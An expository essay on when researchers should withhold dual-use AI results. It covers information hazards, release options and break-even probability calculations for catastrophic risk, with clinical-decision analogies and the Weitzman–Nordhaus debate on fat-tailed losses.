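# When to Withhold Dual-Use AI Research: Decision Thresholds Under Catastrophic Risk

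## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Nearly all science is slightly dual-use, and scientists publish it without hesitation. But a small part of it could help someone do great damage, and the researchers who produced that part have to decide whether to publish it, how much detail to include, and who should have access. Biologists and nuclear physicists have argued over such decisions for decades. The argument divided AI researchers in February 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its text generator GPT-2, as Whittlestone and Ovadya recount in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019). These decisions are usually difficult because nobody knows whether the result is dangerous, and the researcher has to act on a suspicion.

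A team that developed an early method for copying a person's voice from recordings had to decide whether to publish or withhold it. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) used voice cloning as its running example when the technique was fairly new. It described good uses in translation and audio editing, and bad ones in scams, political propaganda and market manipulation. Criminals had by then already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, as Shevlane and Dafoe note in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Voice cloning is a safe example to discuss because it is now widely known.

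The team does not know whether its method would matter to a fraudster. Ovadya and Whittlestone's account implies that he would have to hear of it, believe in it, get it working with the skills he has, and then find that it pays. Some of this has nothing to do with the research. In the United States, for example, it was easy to fake the number a call comes from, so a cloned voice would fit into an existing kind of scam. The team also can't conclude much from a lack of misuse so far, because a capability that nobody has yet misused may be years from misuse or may need only a convenient app.

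### The options between publication and silence

Most of the team's options lie between publishing everything and saying nothing. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort them by what the team releases, when, and to whom.

The simplest option is to delay publication. The team can set a date that leaves time for defences, review the matter every two months, or wait for an outside event such as another group's publication. The team can also publish now and omit details. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a recent and harmless example of omission, measures how people can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite. The paper reports the measurements but leaves out the templates and tools that would have made manipulation easier. It gives three reasons for publishing: companies already sell this kind of manipulation, the measurements help defenders more than manipulators, and without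 them nobody could judge how serious the problem is.

*Staged release* means release in steps, with a check before each one. *Managed access* means giving the sensitive material only to vetted people under stated conditions. A developer can also keep a model on its own servers and let outsiders use it through an interface. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of release for whole models: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open.

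Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a shorter scale for releasing research results, with four levels: public release, redaction, controlled access and delayed release. When researchers delay release, they announce immediately that they are withholding something and why. The proposal rests on the idea that researchers can share evidence without sharing the capability itself. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not the recipe for making the drug.

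Partial openness is already normal in AI. Few laboratories publish a system that anyone can run, and Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute this more often to practical and commercial reasons than to fear of misuse. An outsider therefore cannot infer much from missing code. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks. It found an acknowledgement of the dual-use problem in 57% of the papers and a concrete countermeasure in 15%, or 33% counting general advice on defence. For 43% of the papers, researchers released no code, but they did not give security as the reason. Some may have withheld it out of caution, but we cannot tell from the record.

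A team that withholds a result can publish it later, but it cannot undo publication. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" to describe how access to a technology widens and does not generally narrow again. Managed access only partly reduces this problem, because a developer can close an account but cannot retrieve what the user has learned. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) drew up disclosure rules for the RAND research institute's centre on biological threats. An expert on their panel warned that even sharing information with a government on a need-to-know basis makes further spread very hard to control.

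This asymmetry is a reason to release less at first and more later, but it is not decisive, because waiting does harm that is just as irreversible. People who would have benefited in the meantime go without, and a rival may publish first and make the team's restraint pointless. Restriction also concentrates power in the few groups that hold the knowledge, a harm that Whittlestone and Ovadya weigh directly against the risk of misuse.

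### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) supplied the general term *information hazard*, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes falsehoods, even harmful ones, and physical objects. A stolen vial of virus is dangerous, but the information hazard lies in the virus's genetic sequence. A *dual-use result* is the finding, method, dataset or model itself, and the information hazard is the risk that comes from releasing it.

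Calling something an information hazard does not mean it should stay secret. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information are so large. He also warned that secrecy has often served special interests. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) add in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that, at least in biology, no clear line separates safe from hazardous knowledge. Even an account of how a common medicine works could in principle help someone counteract it, and an alarming discovery may do good by prompting work on a defence.

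Of the types of information risk Bostrom distinguishes, AI researchers mostly need to know about three. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb was enough to set a competent physicist to work, and demonstrating that something is possible shows rivals that their effort will not be wasted. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information, and can arise even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to consider, and a publication that points to the most promising one shortens the search. For example, Lewis and colleagues write that publicly voiced American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin a biological programme.

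For the voice-cloning team, the trained model is a data hazard, the news that cloning works is an idea hazard, and a press release about how well it would fool a bank is an attention hazard. These hazards need different remedies, which can conflict. Withholding the model does not stop the idea from spreading. Keeping quiet about fraud keeps fraudsters uninformed but also leaves telephone companies with no reason to make caller numbers harder to fake. A clumsy attempt at silence may be the worst course. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

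### What an AI team has to release

A single AI project usually yields several things that the team can publish separately, and each helps different people.

| Output | Example | Who gains most from it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | How the choice of website and the number of posts affect what an AI search engine cites | Capable people who could not quite have made the discovery themselves |
| Method | Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in video in real time | People able to build a working system from a description |
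| Code | The program for building Grover, a model that writes fake news articles | Less skilled people, who could not rewrite it from the paper |
| Dataset | Recordings and transcripts for training a voice-cloning model | Groups with some technical ability but no strong researchers |
| Weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) | The full version of GPT-2 | People who cannot afford to train a model |
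| Evaluation result | How much better novices do at biology tasks with a language model's help | People who had not realised that the tool could help them |

The last column draws on Shevlane and Dafoe for findings, code and weights, and on Ovadya and Whittlestone for datasets and the effect of attention. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. The zone differs for each kind of output, so publishing a paper while withholding its code does little to stop experts, though it does shut out amateurs.

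Evaluation results are the least obvious entry, because measuring danger looks purely protective. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measures *uplift*, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the other resources they could use. The study found that language models let people with little training perform at or above expert level on the tasks tested, and the paper describes itself as a potential attention hazard. It reports aggregate results without operational detail, arguing that concealing them would leave the people who write rules and access controls uninformed. That argument is reasonable, though the researchers had a stake in the decision they were making, as authors nearly always do.

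Risk also depends on how outputs combine. Two papers that seem harmless separately may be dangerous together. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the risk of an open model depends on which components are released together. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle. Each piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be the unwritten know-how for making a technique work rather than a research result.

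### Two meanings of "confident"

A researcher who says "I'm not confident that this is dangerous" may mean that she thinks danger is improbable, or that she has no good grounds for estimating the probability. These two meanings call for different actions.

The *hazard probability* is the probability that publishing the result would give someone a real capacity to cause the harm in question. Suppose two teams both estimate it at 5%, but one has watched volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the tool, while the other has only discussed the question informally. One good experiment could move the second team's estimate to 0.5% or 30%, but would probably move the first team's much less. Decision theorists call it *ambiguity* when the evidence leaves a range of probabilities defensible.

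A low probability of harm is usually a reason to publish if the estimate is well founded, but if it isn't, it is first a reason to find out more. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard should usually lead to caution, because underestimating the hazard does more harm than overestimating it. That holds when the worst outcome of publishing is much worse than the loss from withholding, but it is less clear for a result that might save many lives.

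Evidence can be hard to gather about the risks that matter most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a study of whether AI helps people develop biological or chemical weapons may itself breach national security laws or treaties, and that publishing it may create a new hazard. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and governments classify much of the remaining data. As a result, probability estimates for the gravest harms are likely to be among the least well supported.

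Secrecy can make a mistaken risk estimate harder to discover. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said no existing antitoxin would neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for that reason. Lewis and colleagues point out that this decision also limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

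### Severity, tail risk and what would happen anyway

The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, advises restricting access when misuse would endanger public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". Whittlestone and Ovadya quote this advice to show that it is in tension with another of the declaration's principles, that AI research should stay open to all. Another problem is that, read literally, the advice would allow unrestricted access to a result with a one-in-fifty chance of enabling a pandemic.

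The missing term is *severity*, the size of the loss if the worst outcome happens. Lewis and colleagues compare the botulinum toxin with a 2001 experiment in which a modified mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox, killed vaccinated mice. They judged that the worst case for the toxin was a new terror weapon that would be difficult to use against large numbers of people, while the worst case for mousepox was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that threatened civilisation. They concluded that disclosure might need a stronger justification for mousepox. The more severe the worst outcome, the less likely it has to be for withholding to be the better choice.

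*Tail risk* is a small chance of a loss far larger than the typical one, and averages can obscure it. Navaie observes that a 99.9% success rate is excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Coarse scales can also obscure tail risk. Atanda and colleagues score likelihood from one to five and warn that their scale can give a 0.01% chance the same score as a 1% chance, even though the expected loss differs a hundredfold if the loss is the same in both cases. They treat the scores as only one view of the risk and advise particular care with unlikely but grave outcomes, which may include estimating expected losses more directly.

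Severity and probability alone do not measure the effect of publication, because some of the harm might happen without it. The *added harm* of publishing a hazardous result is the expected loss that publication causes. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that attackers would get anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. The AI-search researchers made this kind of argument when they said that companies already sell manipulation.

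The argument that wrongdoers could make a discovery themselves is good only when it is true of the wrongdoers who matter. A hostile state may well have researchers who could build a voice-cloning system unaided, but thousands of petty fraudsters do not. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to consider all possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Lewis and colleagues reach the same view in biology. They argue that sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the adversaries are few and sophisticated, but if they are many and unsophisticated, most of them may never have discovered it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should disregard the likelihood that another team will soon publish the same thing, and should ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

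The same comparison applies to the *benefit*, the expected good that publication does. If the telephone companies already know how voice cloning works, a paper that warns them adds little protection. Shevlane and Dafoe weigh only effects on security and leave out the ordinary gains from science, so a result that does badly on their test may still be worth publishing. For the voice-cloning team, the benefit includes both better translation and better fraud detection, but only to the extent that people would not have had them without the paper.

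## The break-even probability and how it falls as the worst outcome grows

A team can calculate how high the probability of a hazard (p) must be before withholding research is better than publishing it. It needs estimates of the benefit of publication (B) and the added harm it might cause (H), in the same units, such as lives.

Publishing yields B and, with probability p, costs H, so its expected value is B − pH. Withholding yields nothing and costs nothing, so its value is 0. The two choices are equally good when pH equals B, which gives the break-even probability:

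p = B / H

Below this value it is better to publish, and above it to withhold.

The formula assumes the benefit arrives even if the result is hazardous, as when a drug-design tool helps patients and also helps a poisoner. Sometimes the benefit comes only if the result is harmless, for example because governments would ban the tool as soon as the danger became clear. Publishing is then worth (1 − p)B − pH, and the break-even probability is B / (B + H). The two formulas give almost the same answer when H is much larger than B, as is usual with catastrophic risks, but they differ when H is small. If H is half of B, the first formula gives 200%, so the team should publish even if it is certain of the hazard, while the second gives 67%.

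### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that helps design vaccines, and suspects the model could also help someone start an epidemic. The numbers here are invented. The laboratory expects publication to save 50 lives. The worst outcome would be one million deaths. If the model is hazardous, there is a 1% chance that someone will misuse a capability of this kind. Publication accounts for 20% of that chance, and the rest would exist anyway because attackers might reach the same capability by another route.

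Publication therefore adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. H is 2,000 expected deaths, and the break-even probability is 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%. If the laboratory is 98% sure that the model is harmless, publishing saves a net 10 lives in expectation. At 97%, publishing causes a net 10 expected deaths, so the laboratory should withhold.

Because H is proportional to severity, ten times the severity means a tenth of the threshold, as long as nothing else changes:

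| Deaths in the worst outcome | Added harm (H) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | None: publish even if certain of the hazard |
| 100,000 | 200 | 25% |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 20,000 | 0.25% |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 0.025% |

If the worst outcome is 100 million deaths, the laboratory should withhold the model when the probability that it is hazardous exceeds 1 in 4,000. Very few researchers could honestly claim to be 99.975% sure of anything about a new result.

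In practice, the other quantities often change with severity. Fewer people may want to kill 100 million people than want to kill 10,000, and an attack on that scale may be harder to carry out. If the chance of misuse fell from 1% to 0.01% as the severity rose from one million to 100 million deaths, H would still be 2,000 and the threshold would still be 2.5%. The benefit may also grow with severity, if the result helps to build a defence against the same catastrophe. So a team defending a very low threshold has to argue both that the disaster would be very large and that the chance of misuse doesn't shrink as fast as the disaster grows.

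A tenfold error in the share of the misuse that is due to publication moves the threshold as far as a tenfold error in the death toll. If that share were 2% instead of 20%, the threshold in the example would be 25%. Researchers tend to argue more about how bad the worst case is than about what attackers could do without the publication.

The example has only one route to harm, but real results often have several. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from each route by multiplying the expected number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average harm of a success. It then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI and adds up the differences across routes. The same method works for frequent small crimes and for a single disaster, as long as harm is measured in a unit chosen beforehand.

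### Adding managed access

Suppose the laboratory can also offer managed access that keeps 70% of the benefit and 10% of the added harm. Vetted vaccine researchers would save 35 lives instead of 50, and the expected deaths if the model is hazardous would fall from 2,000 to 200. Managed access would then save an expected 35 − 200p lives on net, compared with 50 − 2,000p for full publication.

| Hazard probability | Publish in full | Managed access | Withhold |
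|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 34 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 10% | −150 | 15 | 0 |
| 20% | −350 | −5 | 0 |

Full publication is best when the probability is below about 0.83%, managed access is best from there up to 17.5%, and withholding is best only above 17.5%. At 2.5%, where the laboratory was previously indifferent between publishing and withholding, managed access saves 30 lives on balance.

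Adding managed access as a middle option lowers the probability of hazard needed to rule out full publication and raises the probability needed to justify withholding, because each is now compared with a better alternative. Full publication saves just 15 more lives than managed access and adds 1,800 expected deaths if the model is hazardous, so a probability above 15 / 1,800 is enough to rule it out. Withholding gives up the 35 lives that managed access would save and avoids only 200 expected deaths if the model is hazardous, so it is justified only if the probability is above 35 / 200.

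In general, if managed access keeps a fraction a of the benefit and a fraction c of the harm, the lower threshold is B/H multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − c), and the upper threshold is B/H multiplied by a/c. If the two fractions are equal, both thresholds are B/H, and managed access is never better than the best of the other choices. It helps only when it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* omitted manipulation tools to try to do this.

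The case for managed access therefore depends on whether the restrictions would stop most of the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* represents this with a single multiplier for each way of releasing a model. A public programming interface counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and downloadable weights possibly as more than 1, since users can copy them and remove their safeguards. The paper presents the multiplier as a simplifying assumption. It is a strong one, because a restriction that stops an amateur may do little to stop a state.

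Commey (2026) models that difference in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* He assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders can each find a substitute for a restricted model, for instance by stealing it, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign competitor. In his baseline, this takes attackers 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. At these rates, about 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year of restriction. Releasing the model at the start would therefore add more to the defenders' expected capability at that date than to the attackers'. However, it would also give opportunistic criminals almost the full usefulness of the model, because they have hardly any other way to get one like it.

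Commey compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, downloadable weights with safeguards, and downloadable weights with minimal restrictions. Each option is best under some assumptions, and he doesn't conclude that developers should release their models. How often each option comes out best depends strongly on the ranges he allows for the inputs. He counts the loss from being unable to recall a model as separate from ordinary misuse, and including it can reverse a ranking that otherwise favours release.

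*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is more favourable to early access for defenders. It models the step from one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to its successor, Mythos Preview, as a game between a defender and an attacker. Giving the defender the new model first was better than immediate public release across the whole range of costs it examined. But in this game the attacker stays one generation behind while the defender has early access. Commey's model lets attackers find a substitute during that time, so defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they have their protection in place before the attackers succeed and before the public release. If defenders needed six months on average and had a year's early access, his baseline rate for attackers implies they would manage this about 64% of the time.

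### Waiting in order to learn

A team can also wait and learn more. The economic theory of when waiting is worthwhile comes from conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that in some important cases, uncertainty about an economic activity's environmental costs reduces the net benefit of going ahead, so an efficient policy would generally restrict the activity.

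*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. If the owners preserve the forest now, they can still clear it later, but they can't undo clearing it. Waiting lets them learn how valuable the forest is before they decide. Economists call the value of what the owners learn by waiting the *quasi-option value*. Publishing research is like clearing the forest, because a team can't undo it.

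In the vaccine example, publishing immediately is worth 10 lives if the hazard probability is 2%. Suppose a six-month study would establish for certain whether the model is hazardous, but the delay would reduce the lives saved from 50 to 45. There is a 98% chance that the study shows the model is not hazardous, and the laboratory then publishes and saves 45 lives. Otherwise it withholds the model and loses nothing more. Waiting is therefore worth about 44 lives, more than four times as much as publishing now, even though publishing now passes the break-even test.

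The exact rule, from Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), is that a decision-maker should act now only if the net value of acting exceeds the value of learning during the delay plus the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. In the example, publishing after six months without learning anything would be worth 5 lives, and learning the study's results would add about 39. Waiting is therefore worth about 44 lives, compared with 10 for publishing now.

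Publishing now is sometimes better than waiting. If the hazard probability were 0.1%, publishing now would be worth 48 lives and waiting about 45. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be right. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, which the decision-maker then weighs against its costs as usual. Legal scholars make a similar argument about precaution. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution as accepting a loss to keep the status quo while new information comes in. In the laboratory's case, the loss is the 5 lives that go unsaved because of the delay.

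Delay achieves nothing when further information can't resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD chapter points out. A team that withholds a result "for now" should therefore be able to name the study or event that would change its mind. Delay can also do irreversible damage. In the OECD's climate change example, waiting for better science avoids irrecoverable spending but allows more warming.

The decision is harder when only publication would provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this somewhat strengthens the case for going ahead, since an oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. But they argue that people can usually study environmental costs without developing the land, and that even where some development is necessary, the important question is how much. The same reasoning supports staged release when a team can only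 learn how people will use a model by letting them use it. The first stage should be just large enough to provide that information.

It is unclear how much the value of waiting matters in practice, and the OECD chapter found few attempts to measure it. One study of tropical forest in Costa Rica found that the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By analogy, a team that has hardly thought about B and H should probably improve its estimates of them before refining its estimate of the value of waiting.

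### When to test first

Doctors face a similar decision when they aren't sure that a patient is ill. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, she should treat without testing. She should test only between the two, because outside that range the result wouldn't change what she does.

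*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) gives the example of a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Treatment lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points if there is a clot, and raises it by 1 point through bleeding if there isn't. The doctor should therefore treat if the probability of a clot is above one in nine, or 11.1%. If a definitive test with a 0.2% risk of death is available, the doctor should neither test nor treat below 2.5%, test between 2.5% and 80%, and treat without testing above 80%. The test replaces the single threshold with two, as managed access does.

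In a publication decision, hazard corresponds to disease and withholding to treatment. Suppose the laboratory has a test that correctly flags 90% of hazardous models and correctly clears 90% of harmless ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formulas. With the numbers from the vaccine example, these formulas produce a lower threshold of about 0.28% and an upper threshold of about 19%. If the cost of the test is ignored, the laboratory should publish without testing when the probability of hazard is below 0.28%, test when it is between the two thresholds, and withhold without testing when it is above 19%. Any cost or delay narrows the range in which the laboratory should test.

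Even a reassuring result from this fairly good test would not always justify release. If the laboratory initially thinks that a hazard is 30% likely, such a result would lower the probability to only about 4.5%, still above the 2.5% threshold. The laboratory would then need a better test or a safer way to release the model. Mungan adds in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard decision model recommends too little testing when it treats a graded result as a simple yes or no. Evaluations of AI models also usually produce scores, so the same correction may apply.

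Medicine also provides some evidence about how people set such thresholds without calculating them. In one set of hypothetical cases that de Rooij and colleagues review, doctors decided whether to treat patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. Their choices implied that the probability of tuberculosis had to be above 79.6% for them to treat a stable hospital patient, but only above 3.4% for an unstable one. The doctors set a much lower threshold when a mistake would be more serious, as the theory recommends.

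But the same review found that doctors' intuitive thresholds were much higher than calculated ones. Most said they would not treat for tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations based on expected outcomes gave 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to a death from untreated disease. It isn't obvious which way this would push a researcher, who might withhold too much for fear of causing harm by publishing, or publish too readily to get credit for a discovery. But the evidence suggests that people who rely on intuition can miss the calculated threshold by a factor of ten.

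### Douglas's procedure and the objections to it

In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Douglas applies the same kind of reasoning to dangerous science. His procedure is to list the possible outcomes of each choice, combine them into possible states of the world, give each state a value and a probability, calculate the expected value of each choice, and pick the choice with the highest.

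Douglas's example is a team deciding whether to study how a flu virus could come to spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. No one else would do the research. Douglas works through the four combinations of vaccine and attack and gets an expected loss of 2,500 lives, so the team should not go ahead.

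The expected benefit is 2,500 lives, so the project would break even if the chance of an attack were 2.5%. Douglas's 2.5% is the probability of the attack itself, whereas the 2.5% in the vaccine example is the probability that the model is hazardous, and the chance that publication leads to an epidemic is only 0.005%. Two people who both say they would accept "a 2.5% risk" may therefore be willing to accept very different chances of a catastrophe.

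Douglas deliberately simplifies his example. If someone else might do the research anyway, for instance, the team has to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a certainty. He thinks such complications make the calculation harder but don't undermine it in principle. He then considers six objections, without deciding whether they succeed, and asks how much of the procedure would still hold if they did.

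One objection to using expected value is that no single scale can measure everything that matters. A count of lives saved leaves out disability, fairness, and the loss of privacy that might follow a terrorist attack. Another objection is that the values and probabilities are often guesses. Douglas replies to both that a team should use the best scale and estimates available and treat the answer as an imperfect guide. The team could then choose an option with a lower expected value because it has merits the scale misses or its outcomes are less uncertain.

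This reply is reasonable, but once a team may overrule the calculation, the calculation no longer settles close cases. It is still useful in other cases. In the vaccine example, a team that thinks a hazard is 20% likely doesn't need precise estimates to see that full publication is a mistake. Habbema recommends varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the answer changes. Evans (2015) makes a related criticism in *Dual-use decision making*, that multiplying the size of an outcome by its likelihood neglects the social context in which people use science. A team can include some of that context in its estimates of B and H, but only if it asks who would have the result and what they could do with it.

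Bias is another problem, because people exaggerate dangers that come easily to mind, judge in their own favour, and respond too weakly to the number of victims. This weak response to numbers matters a great deal here, since 100 million deaths may not feel much worse than one million, although the threshold should be a hundred times lower. Douglas replies that experts who rely on intuition are no less biased, and that writing down the numbers may make the bias easier to see. A team could also give the worst outcomes extra weight if people are known to underestimate them.

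Calculation also takes time and expertise that people could use for something else. Douglas suggests that scientists could follow simple rules in ordinary cases and calculate only in hard ones, or leave the calculation to a committee. In his view, maximising expected value could be the correct standard for judging decisions even if scientists would do better by following a rule of thumb. In a separate article, Douglas (2014) argues that scientists still can't leave the weighing of consequences entirely to others.

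Few researchers seem to weigh harms against benefits in print. Of the papers on cyberattack agents reviewed in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, 44% stated both harms and benefits, but only 7% documented how the researchers weighed them and what they decided. Some of the others may have done so privately, but readers can't check those judgements.

The last two objections challenge expected value as the standard. The first concerns risk. If publishing a result has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and a separate 50% chance of doing 100 units of harm, publishing and withholding have the same expected value, but many people would think it right to withhold. The second concerns responsibility. A scientist neither intends an attack nor carries it out, and many moral theories treat harm that someone foresees or allows as less serious than harm that she intends or causes.

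Douglas replies that expected value is still a sensible starting point, since everyone agrees that the size and likelihood of the outcomes matter. Anyone who wants to add other considerations can weight the outcomes differently, but has to say by how much. In the vaccine example, counting each death from an attack twice, out of risk aversion, lowers the laboratory's threshold from 2.5% to 1.25%. Counting each death as half, because a terrorist would be to blame, raises it to 5%.

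The discount for someone else's wrongdoing is the harder of the two to accept. Misuse almost always involves another person's wrongdoing, so the discount would apply to nearly every dual-use result. The victims also lose just as much whoever is to blame. Even a researcher who accepts the discount has to be cautious about the worst outcomes. If 100 million people could die, counting each death as half a death raises the threshold only from 0.025% to 0.05%.

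## Very small probabilities and losses with no clear upper bound

In the break-even formula, p = B/H, H is the severity of the harm, and so far the vaccine laboratory has set it to the number of deaths in the worst outcome. But misuse could cause anything from a small outbreak to a pandemic, so the average loss across all possible outcomes is a more realistic H. For some kinds of harm, that average depends almost entirely on events so rare that nobody has seen one.

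### When the largest events determine the average

Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a given loss falls as a fixed power of the loss, called the *tail exponent*. When the loss is ten times as large, the chance of exceeding it is a hundred times smaller if the exponent is 2, ten times smaller if it is 1, and about three times smaller if it is 0.5.

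Suppose the laboratory has a second, less useful model, which would save 2 lives in expectation. Misuse would kill between 1,000 and 8 billion people, the upper figure being roughly everyone alive. As before, there is a 1% chance of misuse if the model is hazardous, and publication accounts for 20% of that chance.

| Tail exponent | Share of events that kill over a million | Mean deaths per event | Added harm (H) | Break-even probability |
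|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 15,900 | 32 | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 2.8 million | 5,700 | 0.035% |

The threshold falls by a factor of about 1,400 from the top row to the bottom, although the smallest and largest possible losses are the same in both. At an exponent of 0.5, only about 1 in 1,500 events kills more than a billion people, but these events account for nearly two-thirds of the mean death toll. A record of 100 past events would have a 94% chance of containing none of them.

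Data do little to narrow this range. The standard error of an estimated tail exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. If ten past events suggested an exponent of 1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6, and the mean loss anywhere from 2,700 to 9 million deaths. For a kind of misuse that has never happened, the team has no past events to estimate from.

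The cap also affects the mean. Lowering it from 8 billion to 80 million deaths hardly changes the mean at an exponent of 2, but at 0.5 it reduces the mean to about 280,000 deaths, a tenth of what it was. A team that picks a cap for convenience may therefore be setting its threshold without noticing.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this difficulty can affect any cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe with no known limit. He called his main result the *dismal theorem*.

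Suppose that growth in consumption follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very unlikely. People who knew how widely growth varies could safely ignore the extremes. But they have to estimate this variation from a limited number of observations, and it may be larger than their sample suggests. Averaging over the possible values gives a Student-t distribution, which is almost the same as the normal distribution in the middle but has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme events falls more slowly than exponentially. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the normal distribution's.

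Weitzman combines this with a common assumption about risk aversion, that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, so that disasters are large negative values of y, and let f(y) be its probability density. The amount of consumption that people should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future is then proportional to

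∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where η measures risk aversion. As y becomes more negative, the exponential term grows. With a normal distribution, f(y) shrinks even faster, so the integral is finite. With a Student-t distribution, f(y) shrinks only as a power of y, so the exponential term wins and the integral is infinite. Taken literally, this means that people should give up almost everything today to secure slightly more in the future.

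Weitzman makes the infinite result finite by setting a floor below which consumption can't fall, and he links the floor to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of ruin. If η is 2 and people value survival at 100 times their consumption, the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today. If they value survival at 1,000 times their consumption, the floor is 0.1% and the extra unit is worth a million times as much. The analysis may then depend mostly on the value of something like civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

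Weitzman accepts only one legitimate way to avoid the problem: strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. We have such knowledge for many dual-use results. A voice-cloning method might help people commit a great deal of fraud, but it could hardly kill billions. It is much harder to put an upper limit on the damage from a new pathogen that spreads between people.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, then used a simpler model, in which a fat tail produces an infinite result only if risk aversion is at least one more than the tail exponent. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all falls above roughly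 15%, but only 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70%. Even at 2.4, risk aversion would have to be at least 3.4, whereas Weitzman considers 2 plausible.

Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit the Earth, even if the chance were far smaller than one in a trillion trillion. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

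Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered some of this. He pointed out that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, conclusions from those models also depend on an assumption that nobody can check. He added that even a firm limit on how much the climate can warm wouldn't put a useful limit on the damage.

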